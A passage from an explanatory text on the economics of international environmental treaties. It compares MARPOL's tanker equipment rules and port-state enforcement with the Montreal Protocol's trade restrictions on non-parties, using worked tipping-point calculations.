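Detention was a serious threat because a tanker earns nothing while it sits in port. Inspectors could also check for ballast tanks at any time, whereas the evidence of an illegal discharge soon drifted away.

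### How the equipment rules got into the treaty

Most of the industry preferred limits on discharge to compulsory equipment. Oil companies had helped to design the 1969 rules, which replaced earlier ones that they considered impossible to meet. They also owned the cargo, so they gained when independent shipowners had to save oil that would otherwise have gone overboard. From 1964, BP, Shell and Esso put clauses in their charter contracts to reduce tanker owners' costs of keeping the residue on board. Independent owners had less to gain from saving someone else's oil, but they too preferred the limits. Most shipping states agreed, arguing that the limits could protect the sea just as well for less money.

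The United States wanted more, and *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how it replaced Britain as the leading activist state. Britain had been only moderately committed and had limited influence over others. The United States cared far more about the problem, had much more power, and could point to more than 15 years of failed policies.

IMCO's 1973 conference gave it part of what it wanted. The new convention required segregated ballast tanks on new tankers of 70,000 tons deadweight and above. It also halved the total discharge limit for new tankers to 1/30,000 of the cargo. In areas such as the Mediterranean, it banned all discharges where ports had suitable reception facilities. But the conference rejected double bottoms, in which a second watertight floor keeps the oil in if the outer one tears open. Oil companies, notably Exxon, had opposed them on technical and financial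 grounds. The Office of Technology Assessment later found that double bottoms had added only 2.5 to 4 percent to the cost of several new tankers, much less than earlier estimates.

The convention would take effect only after 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. Meanwhile, the Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972 allowed the U.S. Coast Guard to regulate tankers without waiting for a treaty, and some American environmental groups worried that an international agreement would take away that power. In January 1975, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill to require double bottoms with segregated ballast on new American tankers above 20,000 tons that used U.S. ports.

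Foreign ships carried 94 percent of U.S. oil imports, so a rule for American ships alone would have achieved little. Covering every tanker that entered U.S. ports would have achieved more, since the country received about 5.4 million barrels a day by tanker in 1974, roughly a sixth of all the oil that moved by sea.

The United States then proposed that the treaty itself require double hulls, which add a second layer to the sides as well as the bottom. According to Mitchell, other states accepted segregated ballast tanks largely to avoid this more expensive requirement. The result was the protocol of February 1978, which revised the 1973 convention before it had come into force. Heaver and Waters had predicted in 1974 that simple, strong measures would have little chance in negotiations among countries with such different fleets, but they did not account for a major oil importer that could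 make the alternative worse.

### Which tankers needed what

Mitchell summarizes the requirements for large tankers by the date of construction:

| Date of construction | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks |
| After 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing |

The middle row largely reflects the 1973 text, which covered only new tankers of at least 70,000 tons. A tanker counted as new if it was ordered after 1975, begun after June 1976, or delivered after 1979. The revised rules apply from 20,000 tons, with details that depend on a ship's type, size and age (National Academies, *Oil in the Sea III*). Some ships could instead set aside part of their existing cargo tanks for clean ballast.

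The choice in the first row made the rules much easier for owners to accept. Converting an old tanker to segregated ballast meant giving up cargo space on a ship they had already paid for, while crude oil washing let them deliver more of the oil they carried. The full cost of the standard applied only to ships not yet built, so segregated ballast would take many years to spread through the fleet.

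The protocol came into force on October 2, 1983. By 1981 the U.S. Coast Guard had already issued instructions for boarding American and foreign tankers to inspect their equipment.

### Compliance with the two kinds of rule

MARPOL contained both discharge limits and equipment rules, so compliance with the two could be compared unusually directly. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and the industry had strong economic reasons to disobey both. He therefore attributes the difference to the rules' design, since a change in public concern or in the governments involved should have affected compliance with both.

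Owners accepted the $5 million tanks but did not keep to the discharge limits, even though the limits were cheaper to follow and owners had supported them. Following the limits saved $17,000 per voyage, but the saving came from oil that often belonged to somebody else. An independent owner had to use time and cargo space to protect a customer's oil, so the saving is consistent with Mitchell's claim that there were strong reasons to exceed the limits.

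However, the equipment rules differed from the discharge limits in several ways, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered. A breach of the equipment rules was easier to see, more states could punish it, and detention was a harsher penalty than a possible fine in a distant court. There were also far fewer opportunities to cheat, because a crew could break the discharge limits on every voyage, while the owner decided only once, when ordering the ship, whether to install the tanks. After paying for them, the owner had little reason not to use them.

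High compliance with the equipment rules also does not guarantee a cleaner sea. Reese reports estimates from late 1989 that all tankers in service used segregated ballast tanks, which is hard to believe because older ships could choose crude oil washing instead. He warns that it would be optimistic to assume the tanks always worked as intended. He also reproduces a 1985 estimate by the National Research Council that tankers released about 0.7 million tons of oil a year in normal operation, down from about 1.1 million in 1973. The later figure has a range of 0.44 to 1.45 million tons, so releases may not have fallen at all. If they had fallen by then, load-on-top and crude oil washing must have caused much of the drop, because most tankers were built before segregated ballast became compulsory.

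Mitchell attributes the better compliance mainly to enforcement. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994), another of his articles, says the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations and deterring the rest". Barrett puts more weight on network effects and access to ports.

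## Why tanker owners and flag states adopted the standard

Barrett's explanation in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) is that tankers earn their income by calling at ports in many countries, and a coastal state gains by turning away those that fail the standard. Each port that turns them away leaves them with less work, so their owners have more reason to install the equipment and flag states have more reason to join the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg credit MARPOL's success to "strong network externalities" together with coastal states' interest in blocking non-complying ships. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, summarize the book's argument, adding that owners favor wider participation once the group of member countries reaches a critical size.

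Earlier agreements had given owners no such reason to comply. Barrett traces the failures to 1926, when the first international conference on oil dumping reached an agreement that nobody signed. Governments negotiated another in 1935, which never came into force, and then the 1954 treaty, which they could not enforce. Barrett describes the technical standards of the 1970s as "much easier to enforce". Easier enforcement would help explain their success even without a network effect, so each step of his argument needs testing.

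### What a port may demand of a foreign ship

International law leaves ports largely free to do what Barrett describes. Ringbom (2023) explains in *Vessel-Source Pollution* that ships have no general right to enter foreign ports. A ship that enters voluntarily comes under the port state's jurisdiction, and the state can make entry conditional on meeting its rules. The port state's power matters because many ships have only a weak link to their flag state, and few visit its waters.

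Rules about equipment also have a legal advantage over rules about discharges. A tanker without the required tanks is breaking the rule while it sits in port, where the state's authority is not in dispute. If a tanker dumped oil on the high seas, the port state has to show that its law applied there. Australia has tried to get around this problem in its rules for the Great Barrier Reef by defining the offense as entering an Australian port after sailing through certain waters without a pilot. Ringbom finds it paradoxical that equipment rules are easier to justify even though they restrict a ship's freedom most, as its operator cannot change the hull mid-voyage.

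A port state can refuse entry to a tanker with the wrong tanks, so the limits on the port state's power do little to protect such a ship. The port state may have accepted restrictions in other treaties, it must not discriminate, and its penalties should be proportionate. If it wants to prosecute a ship for a violation at sea, the flag state can usually take over the case, though the National Academies note exceptions for major damage to a coastal state and for flag states that have repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.

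MARPOL turned this power into a common procedure. A member state surveys its tankers and issues certificates to those that meet the standard. Inspectors in another member's port check the certificate and look further only if they have clear grounds to doubt it. If the equipment is missing, they can hold the ship until it no longer poses, as Mitchell puts it, a threat to the marine environment. Under Article 5(4), members must also treat the ships of non-members no more favorably than their own. An owner who registers a tanker in a non-member country can therefore avoid the standard only by staying away from members' ports.

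Since any country could have set equipment rules for its own ports, the treaty's main contribution was a single standard. Suppose one importer had required double bottoms, another separate ballast tanks, and a third some other design. A tanker serving all three might have needed all the equipment, and a certificate from one country would have been of little use in the others. With a common standard, one set of tanks and one certificate meet the requirements of every member's ports. The treaty also makes it easier for members to change the standard together, because amendments bind every party that does not object.

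### Who gains when others comply

The standard can spread as Barrett describes only if the gain from complying grows as others comply. This is clearest for shipowners. Mitchell puts the cost of separate ballast tanks at $5 million per tanker plus $1,500 per voyage. Over 20 years with ten voyages a year, that comes to $265,000 a year per tanker, ignoring interest.

Suppose that a tanker earns E dollars a year after running costs, and that it loses a share p of those earnings when ports handling a share p of the oil trade turn it away. Installing the tanks then pays when

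p > 265,000/E

The tipping point here is a share of trade rather than a number of countries. It is about 13 percent if the tanker earns $2 million a year and about 27 percent if the tanker earns $1 million. The United States received roughly a sixth of all oil moved by sea in 1974, so it could have tipped the market alone at the lower threshold but would have needed other importers to join it at the higher one.

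These earnings are only an illustration. Owners would probably lose less than p at first, because they could send their newer ships to the strict ports and their older ones elsewhere. But as more ports closed, the older ships would crowd into the remaining ports and push down freight rates there. The penalty for not complying would then grow faster than the share of trade closed to them.

The oil companies and traders that charter tankers probably strengthen the effect. They do not always know where a cargo will end up, because they can resell it while it is at sea. A tanker that some ports refuse may therefore lose work even on routes where every port would accept it.

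An owner ordering a new tanker has to guess what ports will require long after delivery, because anyone who buys the ship when it is ten years old will want to know where it can trade for the next ten years. Suppose that ports with 20 percent of the trade will eventually turn away ships without the tanks. Without them, the tanker that earns $2 million a year would lose $400,000 a year from then on. The tanks cost $5.3 million over the ship's life, so the ports would have to be closed for a little over 13 years of that life for the owner to recover the cost. An owner who expected the ports to close within the ship's first six years would install the tanks, while one who expected them to close after ten years would not.

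Narita and Wagner study a similar problem among countries choosing a climate technology. In their simplest model, some countries can adopt it immediately and the rest only later. The early group gains from adopting only if the later group follows, and the later group has no reason to adopt unless the early group has. Everyone adopting and nobody adopting are both stable, so the outcome depends on what the early group expects. In the version where countries choose when to adopt and can switch back, the same is true when they are patient, switching costs are low, and the savings from common use are large. If tanker owners were in a similar position, a treaty with a fixed date could have changed which ships they ordered even before inspections began.

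For flag states, the gain from joining depends on how many port states have joined. A registry outside the treaty could save shipowners money while most ports accepted any tanker. Once many ports applied Article 5(4), the registry's ships had to meet the standard anyway but lacked a member's certificate. However, a flag state can join and do little to enforce the rules. In a report for the OECD, *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, Crist (2003) notes that some countries run their registries purely for income and that others lack the staff or money to supervise their ships.

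Many flag states leave inspections to classification societies, which are private organizations that survey ships and certify their condition. Crist reports that stiff competition has led some societies to cut corners to win or keep clients. Competition can instead raise standards if most ports inspect carefully, because a lenient society's ships will keep getting detained and owners will look for a better one. If few ports inspect carefully, owners may prefer the lenient society.

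The effect is weaker at shipyards. A yard that builds every tanker with separate ballast tanks can reuse its designs, and may even find it inconvenient to build one without them. But each ship still has to be larger to carry the same cargo, and the yard has to pay for the extra steel. Mitchell gives only one figure for the cost of the tanks, so we can't tell from it whether they became cheaper as they became more common.

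Barrett's argument starts with port states, the most complicated case. When few tankers meet the standard, a country that turns the rest away may have to pay more to import its oil. That cost falls as more tankers comply. The rejected ships also move to ports that still accept them and may pollute there, which gives those ports a reason to turn them away too. Port states can also share the work of inspection. Crist describes regional groups in Europe, the Asia-Pacific and North America that exchange information about ships.

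But some importers may not care much about oil pollution. As other ports close, old tankers become cheaper to hire, so these countries gain more by letting them in. Their gain from complying therefore falls as others comply, whereas Barrett's argument requires it to rise. The argument works if the countries that care about the pollution import enough of the world's oil.

### What the participation figures show

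MARPOL required 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage to join before it could enter into force, and it took effect in October 1983. By June 2021, its rules on oil had 160 parties with 99 percent of world tonnage, according to Ringbom.

Barrett and Dannenberg compare MARPOL's design to that of a treaty that takes effect at its tipping point. But MARPOL's condition for taking effect counted tonnage by flag, whereas the pressure on owners came from ports. Liberia or Panama could add a great deal of tonnage while importing little of the world's oil. A country with a small fleet and large refineries would add little tonnage, though losing access to its ports could hurt many owners. Meeting the threshold therefore did not show that enough ports had joined to make compliance worthwhile for owners. It may still have reassured flag states that their owners would not bear the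 cost of the standard while most of the world's fleet avoided it.

Nor is the 99 percent figure strong evidence for a network effect in tanker equipment. Ringbom gives figures for the other parts of MARPOL and for two later shipping conventions:

| Subject of the rules | Parties in June 2021 | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 160 | 99% |
| Noxious liquids in bulk | 160 | 99% |
| Garbage | 155 | 99% |
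| Harmful substances in packages | 150 | 98% |
| Sewage | 146 | 96% |
| Air pollution | 100 | 97% |
| Harmful hull paints (separate convention) | 91 | 96% |
| Organisms in ballast water (separate convention) | 86 | 91% |

The garbage rules cover as much tonnage as the oil rules, even though compliance with them depends heavily on what crews throw overboard. Flag states were therefore persuaded to join by something that was not specific to ballast tanks. Port access could explain all the figures in the table, since many of the main shipping conventions do not allow non-members' ships to be treated better than members' ships. Weak enforcement could also explain them all, since a flag state loses little by joining if it does not intend to enforce the rules.

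The figures also depend on a few large registries. The oil rules have 60 more parties than the air pollution rules but cover only two percentage points more tonnage.

### Three other explanations

In his 1994 article, Mitchell attributes adoption of the standard to enforcement. He notes that violations were easy to see, that violators risked detention, and that governments could keep their costs down by using existing arrangements. An owner who expects inspectors to find that required tanks are missing and detain the ship has a reason to comply, however many other owners do.

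This explanation overlaps with Barrett's, because a port cannot turn away noncompliant ships unless it can identify them. But ports also seem to have needed a reason to act. Breaches of the limit on total discharge were easy to detect too, though only at loading ports in oil-exporting states, and in Mitchell's comparison owners complied far less with the discharge limits than with the equipment rules. That comparison combines several discharge limits, so it does not isolate compliance with this one.

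Another explanation is that a few powerful importers, above all the United States, were mostly responsible for the standard's adoption. The American proposal for double hulls supports this, because it pushed other states into the 1978 agreement. The threat worked through access to ports, as in Barrett's argument, but the two explanations differ in how many countries had to act. If one large importer could make the tanks worth installing, the others did not need to reach a tipping point first.

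The later history of double hulls fits this explanation fairly well. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States required double hulls in a 1990 law, without waiting for a treaty. MARPOL then adopted a double-hull standard, and the European Union sped up its timetable after the tankers Erika and Prestige sank off its coasts in 1999 and 2002. In each case a large importer moved ahead of other countries and could keep its rules even though they did not follow at once. Yet the Erika and Prestige were both old single-hulled tankers, still in service around a decade after the American law. The rules allowed older ships to be retired gradually, but the sinkings also show that one importer's decision does not quickly remove bad ships from other countries' waters.

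A third explanation, that compliance was cheap, is plausible for crude oil washing, which saved cargo, but not for separate ballast tanks. On Mitchell's figures, an owner who cared only about costs would have been $18,500 better off per voyage, including the value of the saved oil, by operating an ordinary tanker carefully, and would have avoided spending $5 million on the tanks.

The surplus of tankers after the 1973 oil crisis might still have made the tanks more attractive. These take up space that could carry cargo, so putting them on existing ships would have reduced the surplus and raised freight rates. But each owner would have gained mainly from the space that other owners gave up. This is another cooperation dilemma, and it could explain why some owners wanted a compulsory rule but not why they would install the tanks without one. The final rules also let existing tankers use crude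 oil washing instead, so the rules removed much less capacity than they could have.

A surplus of tankers could even have weakened the threat of losing port access. In the illustration above, halving a tanker's earnings doubled the share of trade that had to close before the tanks paid for themselves. But charterers with plenty of ships to choose from might have been quicker to reject a tanker that some ports refused. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

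The evidence for port access is therefore better than the evidence for a tipping point. The American threat in 1978, the later move to double hulls and Mitchell's comparison of the two kinds of rule all suggest that owners respond when important ports can identify a noncompliant ship and are willing to exclude it. They do not show that owners were waiting for enough others to comply. Narita and Wagner write only that network effects "have been alleged" to play a role in treaties such as MARPOL. A better test would look at which tankers had separate ballast tanks before October 1983 and where they traded. If Barrett is right, owners should have become much more willing to order the tanks as they expected more ports to require them. If the United States was decisive, the tanks should have appeared first on ships that served American ports, with little change when smaller importers joined.

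### Oil pollution after the standard

Operational pollution from tankers appears to have fallen a great deal by the early 2000s. Crist cites a study which found that ships of all kinds illegally discharged more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez spilled (about 37,000 tons), or roughly 300,000 tons a year. In 1973, tankers alone are thought to have discharged 1.08 million tons in normal operation.

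The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one excludes legal discharges and includes ships other than tankers. But even if tankers had caused all the illegal pollution and also released as much as the 1969 limits allowed, about 113,000 tons a year at the 1973 level of trade, their total would still have been well under half the 1973 estimate. Separate ballast tanks probably contributed more to this decline than to any fall before 1985, because most tankers built before 1980 had reached the end of their working lives by the time of the later figure. Crude oil washing also spread over the same period, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

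Much of the remaining pollution had little to do with ballast. According to Crist, the largest source of illegal oil discharges was sludge from heavy fuel oil, the refining residue that most large ships burn in their engines. Tankers, container ships and bulk carriers all produce this sludge. A ship can burn it in an approved incinerator or pay a port to take it, but separate ballast tanks do not stop the crew from pumping it into the sea.

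A ship's equipment for handling oily waste costs about $30,000 a year on average. Disposing of the remaining waste can cost a very large tanker more than $150,000 a year. If the owner lets the equipment break down, the ship has to keep all its waste on board, and the owner has to pay a port from $20 to over $115 per cubic meter to take it. In Crist's examples, dumping this waste illegally saves between about $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. Owners are most tempted to do this with old ships in a weak market. When a ship earns 30 percent less than it costs to run, complying with the environmental rules can take 11 to 15 percent of its revenue.

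Crist estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the fleet persistently broke environmental rules. With about 50,000 ships trading internationally, that would be 5,000 to 7,500 ships. Port inspectors found at least one violation of the rules on storing and disposing of oil on nearly half the ships they inspected. Many of these violations were minor, and some ports target ships that are likely to be substandard, so the figure doesn't show that half the world's ships were dumping oil. Some parts of the world had no strong inspection program.

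An owner who dumps waste at sea can charge less than one who pays to dispose of it, and Crist warns that other owners will be tempted to do the same. The more owners dump, the more business a compliant owner stands to lose, which can make compliance harder.

Crist argues that a fine should at least equal what the owner saved by breaking the rules, and should be much higher if the owner has a good chance of escaping it. If an owner saves $100,000 a year by dumping and has a one-in-ten chance of being fined that year, any fine under $1 million would leave the owner better off, on average, than complying.

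## How the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed the choice to join

The states behind MARPOL could withhold access to their ports, which tankers need to earn money. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had no comparable leverage. A refrigerator that uses CFCs works whatever chemicals other countries use, so a state lost nothing by keeping CFCs while its neighbors gave them up. The treaty itself therefore had to make staying out costly, and Article 4 did this by restricting trade with states that had not joined.

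Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans partly because the chemicals hardly react with anything. This also lets CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, counts extra skin cancer deaths as the main harm and considers the cost of replacing the chemicals modest.

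Pressure for a treaty grew after May 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported far less ozone over Antarctica than anyone had predicted. According to *Capital Chemist*, DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, also saw a business opportunity in substitutes.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required members to hold their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989 and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer. Producers could exceed their own reduced limit by up to 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply those countries.

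The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption of CFCs, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited only production, members could have closed their factories and bought CFCs from non-members. Barrett argues that limiting consumption as well reduces what a state can earn by staying outside the treaty.

### Article 4, clause by clause

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, was weaker in places than the amended version of UNEP's *Article 4*:

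| Subject of the clause | As adopted in 1987 | As amended, for the original substances |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the substances from non-parties | Ban within a year of the treaty's start | Ban from January 1990 |
| Exports of the substances to non-parties | Ban from January 1993, for developing-country members only | Ban from January 1993, for all members |
| Imports of products containing the substances | Ban on listed products | Ban on listed products |
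| Imports of products made with the substances but not containing them | Feasibility study within five years | Feasibility study by January 1994 |
| Non-parties that comply anyway | Possible exemption from the import bans | Possible exemption from the import and export bans |

The original text allowed rich members to export to non-parties but made those exports less attractive by changing how consumption was calculated. Under Article 3, members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from their consumption after 1992 (*Gesetzblatt der DDR*, East Germany's official gazette, 1989). If a member made 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption was 80 tons under the old rule and 100 under the new one. A member already at its limit therefore had to use 20 tons less at home to keep the sale. The amended article replaced this disincentive with a ban on such exports.

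The clause on products closes a gap in the consumption limit, which counts chemicals in bulk but not those inside products such as refrigerators. Without the clause, a country outside the treaty could have built refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to members. The members agreed on a list of products, but any member that objected to the list did not have to enforce it.

Trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them was harder to restrict. A customs officer can check what is in a refrigerator's cooling system, but a circuit board may carry no trace of the solvent that cleaned it. The members asked their technical panel to study a ban in 1992 (UNEP's *Decision IV/27*), concluded a year later that it was "not feasible" at that stage (UNEP's *Decision V/17*), and never adopted one. Barrett thinks the treaty did not need a ban, but he expects the same difficulty to be much more serious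 for a climate treaty, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Making two identical products can release very different amounts, even in the same country.

An outsider could also respond to the bans by building its own CFC industry. Under Article 4, members therefore agree to discourage exports of the technology for making and using CFCs, and not to give new subsidies, loans or insurance for exports that would help outsiders make CFCs. Both rules exempt equipment for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives, so an outsider could still get help to stop using them.

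A non-party can be exempted from the bans if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and it has submitted data to show this. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* gave non-parties until March 31, 1993, to claim compliance and submit their data. Those that did could be exempt from the export bans until the members made a final decision later that year. The members handled Colombia's case in a separate decision, which appears in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*.

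This exception means the bans punish free riding rather than mere failure to ratify. Port inspections under MARPOL work similarly, since a tanker from a non-member country may enter if it has the right equipment. Under both treaties, a state can stay out without penalty only if it bears the cost of complying.

States that had joined the original treaty faced the same kind of choice again each time members extended the trade restrictions to new substances. Under the amended article, a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose limits it has not accepted. A state that had joined the 1987 treaty but not the 1990 amendment could keep trading the original CFCs with members, but UNEP's *Decision IV/17A* set August 10, 1993, as the start of the export ban on the substances added in 1990. Members have since extended the restrictions to the chemicals that replaced CFCs, including hydrofluorocarbons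 (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

### What a ban does to leakage and to trade

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to states outside the treaty. If members make fewer CFCs, the price rises and outsiders have a reason to make more. The outsiders' extra sales offset part of the members' cuts, so the ozone layer is protected less than it should be for what the members spent.

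Even modest leakage can make a small treaty collapse. In the five-player dilemma described earlier, the three contributors get 6 each, compared with 5 if there is no treaty. If outsiders undo a fifth of what the members achieve, each member gets only 4.8, and all three would be better off without the treaty.

Barrett's 2016 article, *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, compares an environmental treaty under free trade with one that bans trade between members and non-members. Under free trade, leakage reduces the benefit of each contribution, and a state still does better to stay out. A ban removes the leakage, but members and non-members also lose the gains from trading with each other, and this loss is what can change a state's decision. As more states join, an outsider loses more trade and a member loses less.

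Stopping leakage protects what members have already achieved, even if no outsider joins. The loss of trade with members gives outsiders a reason to join. A ban on a product that outsiders export only to one another would have neither effect.

### The tipping point of a two-way ban

Let N be the number of states. Let F be a state's private gain from not complying, which equals the cost of compliance minus the benefit the state gets from its own compliance. Let T be the value to a state of its trade with each other state, counting only the trade that the ban would stop. Under the Montreal Protocol, that is trade in CFCs and products containing them.

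Suppose that k other states have joined. If the next state joins, it can trade with those k states, which is worth Tk, but it gives up F. If it stays out, it can trade with the other N − 1 − k outsiders instead, which is worth T(N − 1 − k). The benefit it gets from the others' compliance is the same in either case, so it cancels out. Joining pays when

Tk − F > T(N − 1 − k)

which can be rearranged as

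k > (N − 1)/2 + F/(2T)

The right-hand side is the tipping point, and it must be smaller than N − 1, the number of other states. This requires F, the private gain from not complying, to be less than T(N − 1), the value of trade with all the other states. Otherwise, joining is never the better choice and the dilemma remains despite the ban.

Barrett and Dannenberg derive this formula for tariffs between members and non-members, where T is the difference between free trade and a trade war with one partner. Barrett's 2016 model gives the same result. In that model, a full contribution costs Y and returns a share b of Y to the contributor, so the net cost F is Y(1 − b). If Y is 5 and b is 40 percent, F is 3.

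With five states and F = 3, setting T at 3 or 1 gives the two tariff games described earlier. The net gain from joining is:

| Number of other states that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from joining if T = 3 | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Net gain from joining if T = 1 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

With T = 3, the formula gives 2 + 3/6, or 2.5, so joining is the better choice once three others have joined. With T = 1, it gives 2 + 3/2, or 3.5, so all four others have to join first. If T were 0.75 or less, no number of members would be enough to make joining the better choice.

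More valuable trade lowers the tipping point, but it stays above half of the other states as long as F is positive. When exactly half have joined, a state keeps the same amount of trade either way and saves F by staying out. This is why Barrett and Dannenberg find that full participation under a two-way ban can be the best outcome for everyone but is never the safer choice.

Payments can change that. Since 1990 the Montreal Protocol has offered to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs, and by 2009 rich countries had contributed over $2.5 billion. In the example, a state that is repaid its full cost of 5 and still gains 2 from its own compliance has an F of −2. Its tipping point falls to about 1.7 if T = 3 and to 1 if T = 1. Both are below two, which is half the number of other states, so joining becomes the safer choice.

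Barrett argued in 1999 that the payments to poor countries mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones. He also considers payments necessary for the threat of sanctions to be fair, since some countries may do little to protect the ozone layer simply because they have little interest in it. Penalizing countries that still refuse to join is easier to defend if the payments would leave them no worse off than they would be without a treaty.

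Real countries also differ in how much they trade and with whom. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) studies a climate agreement between two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from warming. In some of its numerical cases, the threat of an embargo sustains a global agreement that would otherwise collapse. In others, the threat is unnecessary, makes no difference, or does harm. A country that can make all its own refrigerators and CFCs has little to lose from Article 4, however many others have joined, which is one reason the clauses on technology mattered.

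### Why members would carry out the threat

A trade ban hurts the states that impose it as well as those it targets, so outsiders may doubt that members will go through with it. Barrett argues that the threat was believable because of leakage, the movement of production to other countries. Leakage weakens a treaty that has no trade restrictions, so governments that had agreed to give up CFCs had a reason to enforce a ban to stop it.

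A rough calculation shows when members gain from banning trade with outsiders. Suppose four of the five states are members, and their cooperation is worth 8 to each of them. Without a ban, the outsider undoes a share l of that benefit, known as leakage. A ban restores 8l to each member, but each loses T, the value of its trade with the outsider. With T = 1, members gain from the ban if leakage is above 12.5 percent. With T = 3, it has to be above 37.5 percent.

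With three members and two outsiders, a ban restores only 6l and loses 2T in trade. Leakage must then exceed a third if T = 1, while if T = 3 no amount of leakage would make up for the lost trade. The three might impose the ban anyway in the second case, because it would lead the other two to join. But a threat that rests on leakage alone is more credible when few outsiders remain. A higher T makes such a threat less credible, even though it makes the ban more effective in the formula. Barrett warns in a 2008 article on climate treaties that potent trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

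For CFCs, T could be large enough to matter to outsiders without costing members much. Members were already giving up the chemicals, so they had less and less need to buy them from outsiders or sell them abroad. Their manufacturers of substitutes also stood to gain from keeping cheaper CFC products out.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol obliged members to stop trading with non-parties from fixed dates, so they did not have to wait for a provocation and then decide whether to react. By 1992 they were deciding which non-parties to exempt. The obligation made the threat more credible than if each government had been free to choose, because a government that kept trading would have broken the treaty. Barrett writes that members never needed to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. This is slightly too simple, but it is right in the sense that once a ban has persuaded every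 country to join, there are no non-parties left to restrict.

The restrictions also carried a legal risk. Barrett thought in 1999 that they plainly violated world trade law's non-discrimination principle, though no country had complained. The exception for non-parties that comply may have made a complaint harder to justify, because an outsider could restore its trade by meeting the same limits as the parties. Retaliation by outsiders is a separate problem, and a more serious one for broader sanctions.

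### When the treaty takes effect

As in the earlier games, an entry-into-force clause can spare states the loss from joining alone. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the Montreal Protocol had such a clause, whose minimum participation level was based on the tipping point. They cite Barrett's 1997 model of trade sanctions for the theory.

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least 11 states or regional organizations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Enough of them ratified in time to meet both conditions.

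Eleven ratifications is far below half of the world's states, so that number alone could hardly have marked a tipping point. The share of consumption comes closer to marking one. Because states differ in size, membership is better measured by trade. If V is the value of all a state's trade in the restricted goods, the state gains by joining when members account for more than 1/2 + F/(2V) of that trade. In the two examples V is 12 and 4, so the tipping points are 62.5 percent and 87.5 percent of trade.

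A two-thirds threshold would have been enough in the first case but not in the second. It is also only a rough guide, because members with two-thirds of the world's consumption might account for nearly all of one country's CFC trade and very little of another's. The condition is consistent with Barrett and Dannenberg's account, but nothing in the article shows that negotiators worked out how many members would be enough to lead the rest to join.

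Other treaties have minimum-participation clauses without trade sanctions. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain why states tempted to free ride would still agree to such a clause. In their model, the states choose the minimum themselves, and this minimum sustains a treaty that only some of them join. The clause can therefore protect members from acting alone even when there is no tipping point.

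The ban on imports from non-members began a year after the treaty took effect, and the ban on exports to them began in 1993. A country outside the treaty in 1989 therefore had to consider how much of its trade would be with members in 1993, much as a shipowner had to consider which ports would be open to a tanker during its working life. If the country expected most of its trading partners to join, it had a reason to join before the bans began.

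### Joining is one game and complying is another

Barrett's 1999 article points out that complying remains a dilemma even when trade sanctions turn joining into a coordination game. In the example with T = 3, a state outside a treaty with four members would gain 9 by joining. If it joined and kept its trade but secretly ignored the limits, it would gain another 3.

Article 4 covers only trade with non-parties, so it does not apply to a member that breaks the rules. The original treaty also did not specify penalties for non-compliance. One might expect states to sign to keep their trade and then continue making CFCs.

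Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out should also be able to deter noncompliance. The worst a member can normally do is behave as it would have outside the treaty. If losing trade is a large enough penalty to make a state join, it should also be enough to make it comply, and the other members should be equally willing to impose it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others threatened to restrict its trade. According to Barrett, the threat worked, though it was more implicit than explicit.

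The argument assumes that others can detect a breach. Ratification is public, but a member can hide a factory or falsify its figures. If members detected only one breach in five, a penalty of 9 would amount to an expected loss of 1.8, which is less than a saving of 3. The trade ban can therefore give states enough reason to join, but inspectors would still have a great deal of work to do to detect breaches by members.

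### How this differs from the tanker standard

Barrett attributes most of the pressure behind the tanker standard to technology and ports. A coastal state that turned away a tanker without segregated ballast tanks reduced the risk to its own beaches, so it had some reason to act even if others did not. By contrast, a member that refuses CFCs from a non-member protects the ozone layer only slightly, shares that benefit with every other country, and may lose a cheap supplier. Members therefore needed a common obligation to restrict trade, which they were willing to honor because they were concerned about leakage.

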